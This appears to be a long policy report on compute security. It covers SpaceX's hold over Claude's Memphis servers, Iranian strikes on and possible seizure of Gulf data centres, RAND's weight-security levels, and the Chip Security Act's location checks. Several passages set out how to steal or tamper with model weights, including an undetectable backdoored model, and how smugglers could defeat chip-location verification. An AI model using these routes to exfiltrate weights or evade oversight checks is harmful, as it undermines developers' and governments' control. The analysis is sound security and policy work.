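SpaceX could stop Claude in Memphis without waiting out the notice period, because whoever runs the building can cut the electricity in seconds. The contract makes this expensive, because Anthropic could sue and would presumably stop paying. Anthropic appears to have provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, judging by Bloomberg's identification of an unnamed customer in SpaceX's accounts. Losing that income would probably deter SpaceX more than a lawsuit, but it might not deter Musk if he believed that Claude was harming humanity.

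A shutdown would reduce Anthropic's capacity, but the company would still have Claude because it has other data centres and other copies of the weights. Anthropic raised customers' usage limits for Claude when the Colossus deal began, and a sudden loss would probably force it to lower them again. Andrew Moore, a former head of Google's cloud AI business, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead. The company is also leasing chips directly and placing them in buildings that others operate for it. A landlord there could still turn off the power, but would have no right to keep the chips or rent them to someone else.

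Spare capacity elsewhere doesn't protect the weights from being copied. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which would fit on a drive the size of a pack of cards and could be transferred in about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second. Anthropic would notice a shutdown at once but might never find out that the weights had been copied. SpaceX has an obvious commercial use for a copy, since Grok competes with Claude. Taking one would be illegal, though, and if discovered would probably deter other companies from renting from SpaceX.

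Contracts can forbid SpaceX's staff from opening the servers, and Anthropic can encrypt the weights, though the 2025 attacks on confidential computing make encryption a weaker protection while Claude is running. The reported lease terms cover neither protection. SpaceX would still need skill and secrecy to copy the weights, but not to shut Claude down.

Altering Claude would be harder still, because SpaceX would have to do it without Anthropic noticing. Anthropic could send the same questions to Memphis and to another site and compare the answers, allowing for differences in rounding. This would probably expose a cheaper substitute model or a crude change to the weights, but it would miss a backdoor activated by a secret trigger, for the same reason that the bank's tests would.

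## Data centres in the Gulf: destruction and seizure

SpaceX would lose rent and probably face a lawsuit if it shut Claude down in Memphis. Those risks would not deter an enemy army, and would do little to deter a government from taking over a data centre on its own territory. Attack and seizure are both dangers in the Gulf, where states are building some of the world's largest AI sites and where Iran attacked several data centres in 2026.

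### The strikes of March 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Early on 1 March, drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Another drone struck near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. AWS reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting, according to The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra*.

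Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain because it supplied intelligence to the US military, as EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports. The United States and Israel attacked data centres in Tehran that had links to the Guards, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*.

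AWS divides each region into zones of one or more data centres, so that a fire or flood in one zone leaves the others running. The drones badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE. Customers had trouble with rented servers, file storage, databases and the console they use to manage their accounts, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. Some banks' services also failed. AWS engineers worked around part of the damage in software, but other services had to wait for building repairs.

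Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) reported that the UAE authorities also stopped machines by cutting the power to a burning site, and that AWS then had to wait for permission to turn it back on. The authorities had good reason, but the episode shows that even a friendly host state can decide when a data centre runs.

Separate zones protect customers against accidents because accidents are mostly independent. If each of two zones had a 1% chance of burning down in a given year, both would burn down in the same year about once in 10,000 years. But an attacker can choose to hit both in one night. AWS said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its multi-zone services could withstand, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026).

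### What customers saved and lost

AWS told customers to move their workloads to other parts of the world, where it had plenty of capacity. Nation Thailand's *Drones strike three AWS data centres in UAE and Bahrain* reports that it was running 123 zones in 39 regions. Most customers in Bahrain moved before April, when damage to a second zone took the whole region offline. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site and that Iranian state media said it had been destroyed.

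On 15 September AWS gave up on recovering some of the data. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reports that data customers had kept only in Bahrain, or only in one particular UAE zone, was permanently lost. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and replacing equipment there. It promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

Iran stopped the sites without any access to Amazon's software. That software kept running in dozens of other places, and a customer with a recent backup elsewhere could start again. An AI developer that keeps copies of a model's weights in several countries could do the same, but it would need spare chips to run them. Anthropic's shortage of computing power in 2026 shows that even a leading company may not have spare chips.

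Jesse Marks, who runs a research consultancy, told EnterpriseAM that a large cloud company can shift work between countries fairly easily, while a state that runs its own data centre may have nowhere to send it. One answer is a "digital embassy", a set of servers in another country that remains under the owner's laws. Estonia has kept copies of its core databases in Luxembourg since 2019, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter without Estonian approval. No Gulf state has such an arrangement yet. A digital embassy would protect a state's data from missiles at home, but the state would depend on its host to honour the agreement.

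### What a host state would gain

The UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, which is supposed to reach 5 gigawatts, makes seizure a practical question. Its first phase, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, should have 1 gigawatt, including 200 megawatts due in 2026. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42, the Emirati company leading the project, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The government would therefore be unlikely to need soldiers to take over the campus. The UAE has given no sign that it wants to seize anyone's machines, but that could change over the life of the buildings.

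A host country that seized a data centre would most obviously gain the chips. AI chips now on sale don't need continuing permission from their maker to run, and whoever takes the building also gets its power and cooling. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, 200 megawatts would run about 100,000 chips and 5 gigawatts about 2.5 million. The host could use them without stealing a model, because many developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download.

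It would have more trouble with spare parts. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips in 2024, it recorded 148 interruptions from faulty chips and 72 from faults in the chips' memory over 54 days. If each of those faults had ruined a different chip, the rate would be:

220 ÷ 16,384 ≈ 1.3% in 54 days, or about 9% a year

At that rate, three-quarters of the chips would still work after three years and 62% after five. Losses might be smaller, since technicians can clear some faults by restarting or repairing a machine. But a large cluster also needs working pumps, cables and network switches, and the host could no longer order these from the original suppliers. It would have to strip broken machines for parts or buy through smugglers.

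In 2022 Russia let its airlines keep more than 400 planes that belonged to foreign leasing companies. Western manufacturers stopped supplying parts, yet many of the planes were still flying years later. Seized AI chips would probably stay usable for several years too, but they would lose value faster than airliners, because Nvidia brings out a better generation about once a year. By the third year the host country might have plenty of working chips and still be well behind everyone who could buy new ones.

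Stored model weights would be of little use to the host if the developer had encrypted them and kept the keys in another country, much as a passcode known only to its owner protects an iPhone. A model in use is more exposed, because the chips need unencrypted weights to run it. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) therefore call for tamper protection around the parts of an AI chip that handle unencrypted data. They point out that the memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depends on the server's main processor, which researchers broke into in 2025.

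A host that wanted the weights would have to keep the machines running, since most of the unencrypted copies disappear when the power goes off. The owner would want to shut the machines down as fast as possible, but the host could cut the site's outside connections first, so a remote shutdown command might never arrive. The servers could instead erase their keys automatically whenever they lost contact with the owner, but then a damaged undersea cable would also take the site offline.

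A host that wanted the model's weights more than the chips would do better to have the building's technicians secretly tap a few servers than to send in soldiers, which would alert the owner. The owner, still apparently in charge, would keep sending keys and new versions of the model. After copying a version, the host would also have the chips to run it and the software that describes its structure, which was on the same servers.

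Customer data raises much the same problem. Files that customers encrypted with keys held elsewhere would stay unreadable, but the host could read prompts and documents as the machines processed them. Marks uses the term "panopticon effect" for the idea that whoever controls a data centre can in theory see what runs inside it. The people affected might live far from the Gulf, since American companies hope to serve much of Asia and Africa from there. The host may already be able to get some of their data through a court order to the operator.

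### What the owner could do from abroad

As soon as the owner knew about a seizure, it could refuse to release more keys, close the site's accounts and stop sending new versions of its models. This would protect everything the host had not yet decrypted, but would not affect any copy the host had already made.

Withdrawing software support would take effect more slowly. The installed software would keep working, and Nvidia publishes its ordinary drivers online, where a government could download them under another name. The host would lose help from the maker's engineers, replacement parts under warranty and some paid programs. Those losses would matter most at a site where tens of thousands of chips work on one task, because a single bad connection can interrupt the whole task. They would matter less if the host used small groups of chips to answer questions with a published model.

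The United States could do more damage by refusing to sell the host any more chips. It could also freeze or seize Emirati assets on its territory. Core42, a G42 company, is expanding a data centre in New York state from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis, according to EnterpriseAM, and other Emirati investments are much larger. By seizing the data centres on its own soil, the UAE would be giving up future chips and foreign assets for machines that start to age immediately. That is a poor trade in peacetime, though a government fighting for survival might still make it.

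Customers in the Gulf worry that an American supplier or the American government might turn off a service they rely on. Cormac Watters, an Oracle executive, said that conversations with them now begin with sovereignty and who holds "the big kill switch", according to The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026). An American company that runs its own software in Abu Dhabi can cut off its customers from abroad, and the UAE can shut the company out by closing the building.

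### Five levels of security for model weights

Companies and governments usually discuss the protection of weights in terms of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. The levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND. RAND interviewed specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to bribing an employee, and defined each level by the attackers it should stop.

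| Level | Attackers | Building | Staff | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | An ordinary cloud data centre | Basic security training | Check that software is reputable |
| SL2 | Professionals after easy targets | Guards and a visitor log | Regular training | Review suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Searches for intruders and hidden devices | A programme to detect disloyal insiders | Choose hardware with security in mind |
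| SL4 | Leading states' routine operations | More guards; no personal devices near the weights | Occasional integrity tests | Audit the code in devices; run only approved software |
| SL5 | The most capable states' top priorities | Supervision of everyone who enters | Protection for executives and key staff | Make parts in-house or buy from extremely reliable suppliers |

Each level includes the ones below it. SL3 also requires two independent layers of defence, SL4 four and SL5 eight, because RAND assumes that a capable attacker will get through some of them.

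From SL4 upwards, special hardware limits how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. If the only way out carried 1 megabit a second, copying a terabyte of weights would take:

8 trillion bits ÷ 1 million bits per second = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days

Under this measure, a hacker would have to avoid notice for three months. RAND's experts disagreed about it, and some thought it would hinder legitimate work. It would not delay a government that had seized the building, because the government's technicians could remove the drives.

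RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". A non-profit task force has since published a draft standard in which Thiergart and colleagues begin to work out what SL5 would require. The task force consulted security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Thiergart and colleagues plan for an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and as much as $1 billion.

They propose a building based on American rules for handling classified information. It would have entrances that admit one person at a time and shielding to block the faint radio signals that computers give off. Its network would have no connection to the internet. The weights would stay in a separate enclosure inside that network, where machines run only approved and signed code. People working near the weights would have to pass a long background check and work in pairs, and investigators would inspect components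 for tampering before installation.

No company can add all this to a finished data centre in a few months. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and says they must start on buildings and chip designs years earlier. It doubts that private background checks are good enough against a foreign intelligence service, and has not settled whether long-distance links between sites would be safe even if encrypted. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that reaching SL5 needs a national programme covering hardware, software, staff and buildings.

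AI companies do not publish the security levels they have reached, as a speaker noted in the FAR.AI talk *Security*, so outsiders can't measure the gap site by site. The evidence still suggests the gap is large. RAND and the task force both concluded that SL5 needs technology that was not yet on the market, and the 2025 attacks on confidential computing weakened one of the main protections RAND had recommended for SL4. A later RAND study considered the know-how behind AI models, which is harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories.

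These levels are also a poor guide to seizure. RAND's list of attacks includes an armed break-in and a military takeover, but most of its analysis concerns a foreign state stealing weights in secret. RAND warned that companies would have a "significantly harder time" in countries whose intelligence services use state power against targets on their own soil. Guards and locked doors can delay a thief until the police arrive, but they are much less useful when the police themselves have come to seize the building.

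### Conditions on American chips

Washington's main influence over the Gulf sites comes before the chips arrive. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, which did not list them. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the possibility of publishing the requirements as part of a clear roadmap for exports to the Gulf. Publication would give outsiders some way to judge whether the requirements cover a seizure or only smuggling.

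In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in American data centres.

In July 2026 the Commerce Department went further and dropped the export licence requirement for many Emirati buyers. The rule, published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), covers UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, and eight American companies, among them Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. G42 and Core42 are also exempt until 6 April 2027. If they have not become American companies by then, they will have to apply to keep the exemption. An American export officer in the UAE works with the local authorities to stop smugglers from sending chips elsewhere. Location checks on the chips are meant to address the same problem.

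Saudi Arabia has less secure access. June Park of Singapore Management University told EnterpriseAM that Humain relies on a licence the United States can revoke. The UAE's position could also change. Before the November elections, Democrats in Congress said that if they won control, they would investigate whether an Emirati investment in the Trump family's cryptocurrency business had influenced the chip approvals.

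Export rules decide who may receive a chip, and they work best while the buyer still wants more. They do not change where a chip is after delivery. Even if G42 became an American company in April, its machines would still be in Abu Dhabi, and the same local staff could unplug them. But the July rule probably makes seizure less likely, because the UAE's government can now buy advanced chips openly and has little reason to take someone else's.

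### Whether to build in the Gulf

Supporters of building data centres in the Gulf cite a shortage of electricity, since training and running large models takes enormous amounts of it. The Gulf has cheap energy, empty land and state funds willing to pay. The Middle East Institute argues that the United States can stay ahead of China only by adding to its total computing power, and that it needs foreign partners to do so. If most Gulf computing depends on American chips and software, the United States also gains influence over how the region develops AI.

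Work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has continued during the war without widespread stoppages, though insurance costs have risen sharply, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute points out that Ukraine has built computing infrastructure under constant Russian attack. But Ukraine is a less encouraging example than he suggests, because in 2022 it protected much of its government's data by copying it to data centres in other countries.

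Iran also remains a threat. In April its armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target, with a map of its location near an air base that hosts American troops. By September, OpenAI had still not signed a lease for the fifth of the Abu Dhabi campus it was expected to take. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened any government or company in the region that gives land, money or energy to AI firms he accuses of aiding attacks on Iran.

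Emirati officials are likely to spread the campus over several sites, according to The Straits Times. They are also considering air defences, underground halls and, for the most sensitive data, rooms inside mountains. These changes would make it much harder for Iran to disable the whole complex at once, but would not protect a foreign tenant from the UAE, which would control the tunnels and the air defences. Spreading out also makes theft harder to prevent, because every site that holds model weights needs its own guards, vetted staff and shielded rooms.

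The case for building in the Gulf is therefore strongest for work whose loss a company could withstand. A developer that ran only published or older models there would risk expensive chips, which it could insure or at least replace. If it sent its newest model, it would risk a loss it could never reverse. But Stargate UAE's backers are promising access to the newest models. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said the project will be able to connect every Emirati government agency and business to the most advanced AI models in the world.

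## Tracking exported AI chips: the Chip Security Act

The Gulf campuses are too large to hide, and an American export officer works nearby. Most exported AI chips are harder to track. A server with eight of them fits in a crate, and a customer in Malaysia who has taken delivery can put the crate on another ship. The policy researcher Tao Burga says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that American officials have no reliable way to know where a chip goes after its first export.

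The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since October 2022. Congress seems likely to pass the Chip Security Act within weeks. The act would require exported AI chips to come with a way to check whether anyone has diverted them to China, but it would not stop a smuggled chip from working.

### How many chips reach China

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had moved AI chips into China equivalent to 660,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of China's total AI computing power and 3% of the world's.

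Epoch AI reached this number using two methods. The first added up the cases in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get a middle estimate of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell, for a middle estimate of 700,000. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both methods rely on press reports and probably count some of the same chips. The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists find about a quarter of all smuggling, but allows for a range of 10% to 80%.

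Two cases account for most of the known total. American prosecutors accused several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that passed them on to China, though in the indictment they explicitly state only that $510 million worth arrived. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation in the United States and says it obeys export law, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026).

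Newer cases are similar. On 1 October 2026 American authorities arrested a man accused of sending China more than $300 million of servers using paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore, as El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports. On 30 November the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said servers reportedly found in Shanghai were ones it had shipped to a Malaysian customer a year earlier, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance*.

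An Nvidia spokesperson played down the smuggling, saying that the diversion in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent, "a drop in the bucket" beside the computing power China already has, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). That percentage covers only what prosecutors have found, so Epoch AI's higher figure could also be right. Nvidia's description is harder to defend if smuggled chips make up anything like a third of China's AI computing power.

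### From a 2025 bill to the 2026 defence act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat who once designed computer chips as a scientist, led the work on it in the House. Besides tracking chips, Foster's original plan would have prevented unlicensed ones from starting, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling China new bill*.

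A draft amendment in August 2025 would have added a version of the Chip Security Act to that year's defence bill, but the amendment did not become law (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). By July the measure was in a package of amendments to the Senate's next defence bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Foster said the scandal in November over Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed had increased his colleagues' support. The Trump administration had discussed the bill with Congress but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

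By 3 December, the negotiators needed only the approval of Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported the next day that the bill had changed little and that the final defence package should be released within days. As of 5 December 2026, both chambers still had to vote on the package and the president had to sign it. It looks likely to become law, since Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

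### What the bill would require

Since the negotiators had made few changes, the best guide to the final law is probably the full text that Huizenga (2026) proposed on 28 June in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It covers advanced AI chips, and computers containing them, if their makers design or market them for data centres. It excludes ordinary processors, network switches, any chip inside the United States, and gaming cards, although some gaming cards are powerful enough to need an export licence. In October the security firm Lava found 1,156 RTX 4090s, a restricted gaming card, at Chinese internet addresses.

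Each covered chip that someone exports, or transfers within a foreign country, would need a "chip security mechanism". The original bill, as U.S. Congress published it, defined this only as a security mechanism in software, firmware, hardware or physical form. The June text gives examples:

- regular inspections or inventories at the buyer's approved site
- regular statements from an American company, or another that the Commerce Department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for
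- signals between the chip and a trusted server that show roughly where the chip is
- any other method that shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The bill's "attestations" are statements made by people at the company, not produced by a key inside a chip. They count only if the company keeps secure control of the chips throughout, including during repairs and disposal. This arrangement would suit Amazon or Microsoft running its own data centre abroad.

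Commerce would choose among the methods and could set different rules for different regions and companies. The bill would therefore not necessarily make any chip report its position, although it is known as a tracking law. The August 2025 draft required a mechanism "that permits location verification". The June text instead requires a reliable way to tell whether a chip has gone to a prohibited country, which an in-person inspection can provide.

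| Time after the bill becomes law | What Commerce would do |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Begin studying possible mechanisms |
| 210 days | Report its plans to Congress |
| 270 days | Publish draft rules |
| 1 year | Issue final rules and start requiring mechanisms |
| 2 years, then yearly for three more | Report on stronger mechanisms |
| Up to 2 years after such a study | Require stronger mechanisms, if it chooses |

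If the president signs the bill in December 2026, exported chips might not need a mechanism until December 2027. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the original deadline was 180 days and that stronger measures could now take four years.

Commerce's final rule "may include" a duty to report any chip whose mechanism fails to confirm that it is in a permitted place, once the company has had reasonable time to investigate or make repairs. The duty would also cover signs of tampering. The version that the committee passed in March required the rule to include this duty. The change matters because a failed check does little good if nobody has to tell the government about it. Commerce could also choose to keep a register of every exported chip's location and user. It could waive any of the requirements if it found, among other things, that they were an undue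 burden on American competitiveness.

Supporters overstate what the bill does about off-switches. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that the bill "explicitly forbids" them. The text states only that nothing in it directs Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would make a chip stop working outside an approved area). This does not ban building such a switch, and the later studies must even consider ways to prevent unauthorised use.

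### Timing a chip's answer

The third method on the bill's list, ping-based location verification, depends on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, which is a fresh random number. As in attestation, the chip signs the number with its private key, and the signature tells the server which chip replied. The server also measures how long the reply took. Since the signal had to go out and come back, the chip can be no further away than

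distance = speed of signal × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the reply takes 10 milliseconds. Light travels 300,000 km a second in a vacuum:

300,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

Light in ordinary glass fibre moves at about two-thirds of that speed:

200,000 × 0.010 ÷ 2 = 1,000 km

The chip is therefore within 1,500 km of the server, whatever equipment its holder has. The signal probably travelled through ordinary fibre, which would put the chip within 1,000 km, but it may have used faster radio links. The chip is usually much closer than either limit because cables take detours and the chip needs time to sign.

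A trusted server in Singapore could time replies from a chip licensed for a data centre in Johor, the part of Malaysia next to Singapore. If the chip is in Johor, a reply might take a millisecond or two. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so even at the speed of light a reply from there would take more than 13 milliseconds. A reply within 13 milliseconds therefore shows that the chip is not on Hainan or the Chinese mainland, without identifying the building it is in.

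The check works less well near a border. Light can travel the roughly 150 km from Hanoi to China and back in one millisecond, and ordinary network delays can easily exceed that. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Servers in several cities can narrow the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them.

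Satellite positioning is unreliable because its signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Internet addresses are not much more reliable. Lava also found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips, which need a licence for China, at Chinese internet addresses, but warned that the chips could have been elsewhere, with their traffic routed through China.

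### What the holder can do about it

A smuggler who has moved the chip to Shanghai would gain nothing by leaving a small computer in Johor to forward each challenge, because the challenge would still have to travel to Shanghai and back. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so the reply would take at least 25 milliseconds. The computer cannot answer by itself without the chip's private key, and it cannot prepare an answer in advance because each challenge is new.

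The holder can always slow the chip's reply, but as Autumn Dorsey's commentary in the Washington Examiner explains, this only enlarges the area where the chip might be. If that area grows to include China, the company has to explain the delay. A busy network can also slow replies, so the server should send many challenges and use the fastest reply. A chip that is actually in Johor will sometimes reply quickly, so if a thousand replies all take more than 25 milliseconds, congestion is unlikely to be the cause.

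A smuggler can forge a chip's answers by copying its key to a cheap computer in Johor and shipping the chip to Shanghai. The computer then answers every challenge correctly and on time. Researchers extracted keys of this kind from Intel and AMD server processors in 2025. A smuggler would need a key from every smuggled chip, because the server requires a separate answer from each one, whereas someone deceiving cloud customers needs a key from only one genuine processor. That extra work might not be enough protection. If the smuggler could extract a key in three minutes, as in one of the 2025 attacks, 10,000 chips would take 500 hours, and the labour would cost little compared with a shipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

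Inspections guard against this better than more accurate timing would, because an inspector at the building in Johor would find a few small computers instead of the racks.

### Why silence is informative

Disconnecting the chip is much easier. A smuggled chip in Shanghai can train models without responding to a server in Singapore, and nothing in the bill would make it stop. The lack of a response does not reveal the chip's location, but it gives investigators a reason to look, provided that chips that haven't been smuggled normally respond.

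Suppose 10,000 exported chips include 300 smuggled ones, which matches Epoch AI's 3%. The smuggled chips never answer. Of the other 9,700, suppose that 1% are silent in a given month because of breakdowns or network faults:

- silent and smuggled: 300
- silent but innocent: 97

About three-quarters of the silent chips are then smuggled, compared with 3% of all the chips. Smuggled chips would also tend to go silent in batches. If 2,000 chips from one Malaysian buyer stop responding in the same week, breakdowns are probably not the cause. An official could send an inspector to the buyer's address and delay its next order.

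This calculation fails where honest customers have a good reason to disconnect their chips. The draft SL5 standard, for instance, would keep the network holding a model's weights off the internet. A developer that followed it could not let its chips answer an outside server and would have to accept inspections instead. The bill's range of options is useful here, but it also gives smugglers a plausible excuse when their chips don't respond.

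*U.S. embeds location tracking devices in AI chip shipments*, a Reuters report in Harapan Daily, revealed that officials already track some suspicious shipments by secretly putting location devices in them. A smuggler who finds such a device can throw it away and keep the chips. The secret key inside a chip is much harder to remove, but a smuggler can still avoid revealing the chip's location by never using the key.

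Detection can deter smuggling only if someone involved has something to lose. American officials cannot collect chips from a building in Shanghai, but they can prosecute a broker who travels abroad or stop a cloud company from buying more chips. A shell company set up for one order has no future business to protect, but if its chips stop reporting their location within a month, the people behind it need a new company and new paperwork for the next shipment. The Supermicro scheme, by contrast, allegedly kept growing for as long as it ran.

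### Whether tracking is practical

The most thorough public assessment is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. They conclude that officials could deploy location checks at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", and that the checks would produce leads and make smuggling more expensive. They also warn of serious shortcomings that have received too little attention.

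The CSET team compared the available methods on accuracy and on how well officials can verify, secure and repeat them. It found signal checks more robust than video inspections, inventory software or having owners mail chips in. Signal checks also cost less than physical inspections as the number of chips grows, but the team recommends using both, with inspectors following up on leads from the signal checks. It also recommends letting companies try different methods before the Commerce Department chooses any.

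It also proposes that one organisation keep track of where every chip should be, even after several sales. Otherwise each seller could assume that the next one was checking. An independent body would run the servers, because a chipmaker has an incentive not to find out that its customers are smuggling chips.

IAPS's earlier proposal, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, was more optimistic, estimating that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That may be plausible for the servers and the code, but a team of inspectors visiting data centres across Asia would cost much more.

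In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia seems to have said otherwise in private. Foster told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the technical details with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). He said they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

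Foster is a cosponsor of the bill and the only witness, but other evidence supports him. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100. In December 2025, Nvidia announced a monitoring program called Fleet Intelligence and confirmed that it could show which country a chip was in. On 30 November 2026, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to answer questions in Congress, Nvidia said that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its AI chips must use the program (The Korea Times, *Nvidia adds AI chip tracking, security chiefs ahead of Huang's hearings*, 2026). That requirement is hard to reconcile with the claim that the technology is infeasible.

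Fleet Intelligence would still leave a lot uncovered. It runs on just over 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported, and Nvidia gave no date for the new requirement. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026) explains that the chip signs its readings, including network delay, with a factory certificate, and that the readings then go to Nvidia's verification server. But TechCrunch reported that the program "does not provide data directly to Nvidia" and cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. If TechCrunch is right, Nvidia may not notice when a customer's chips stop reporting.

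The security objection is stronger than the feasibility objection. Nvidia has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." A signal check need not read any customer's data, but any monitoring software gives attackers another target. In October Lava disclosed that a flaw in another Nvidia monitoring tool let strangers crash it over the internet without a password, and many owners had left the tool open, which let anyone see which chips they had. Nvidia fixed the flaw. Critics also doubt that any single scheme can follow chips through the many ways companies install and move them, as Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argued in 2025.

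Some of the bill's supporters could presumably gain business from it, too. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology signed a letter supporting it, according to an NBC News report in Slashdot's *US Bill Would Mandate AI Chip Location Tracking to Thwart China*.

### Inspections with advance notice

Rehman, who says the analysis is not deeply researched, has found a real weakness in the inspections. The bill calls for them to be "periodic" but doesn't say they must be unannounced. A company that knows the date could hide chips it should not have, or borrow some to replace those it has sold. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason.

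Commerce could fix this in its rules, since nothing in the June text prevents it from requiring visits at short notice. Inspectors could also have every chip in the room sign a challenge while they watch, then compare the responses with the list of chips the company bought, which would expose both borrowed chips and empty cases. But if Commerce accepts an annual visit by appointment in place of signal checks, a smuggler will have most of a year between visits.

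### Traces in published models

Investigators can sometimes learn which chips a company used without help from whoever holds them. Training starts by filling a model with numbers that look random but come from a fixed procedure, and the way a chip lays them out depends on its design. The researcher Will Depue found that some of these starting numbers remain after training. In November 2026, according to Fakti's *AI’s “DNA” reveals China’s secrets*, he exactly reproduced 445 complete rows of one DeepSeek model's starting numbers on a B300, while an older H100 gave different results. He found traces of Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the B300, in six models from four Chinese companies. His method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had already said which chips they used.

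A company can avoid leaving this evidence by generating the starting numbers on another chip, or by not publishing its weights. The traces also show what kind of chip was used but not where it was, and Chinese companies can rent Blackwell chips in other countries. Since 19 November, a Commerce rule has required licences for some shipments to data centres that supply Chinese companies with a lot of computing power, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026). Location checks do not help to enforce that rule, because a chip in Johor that responds in two milliseconds passes the check even if a company in Beijing is training a model on it.

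## Off-switches and sealed enclosures for AI chips

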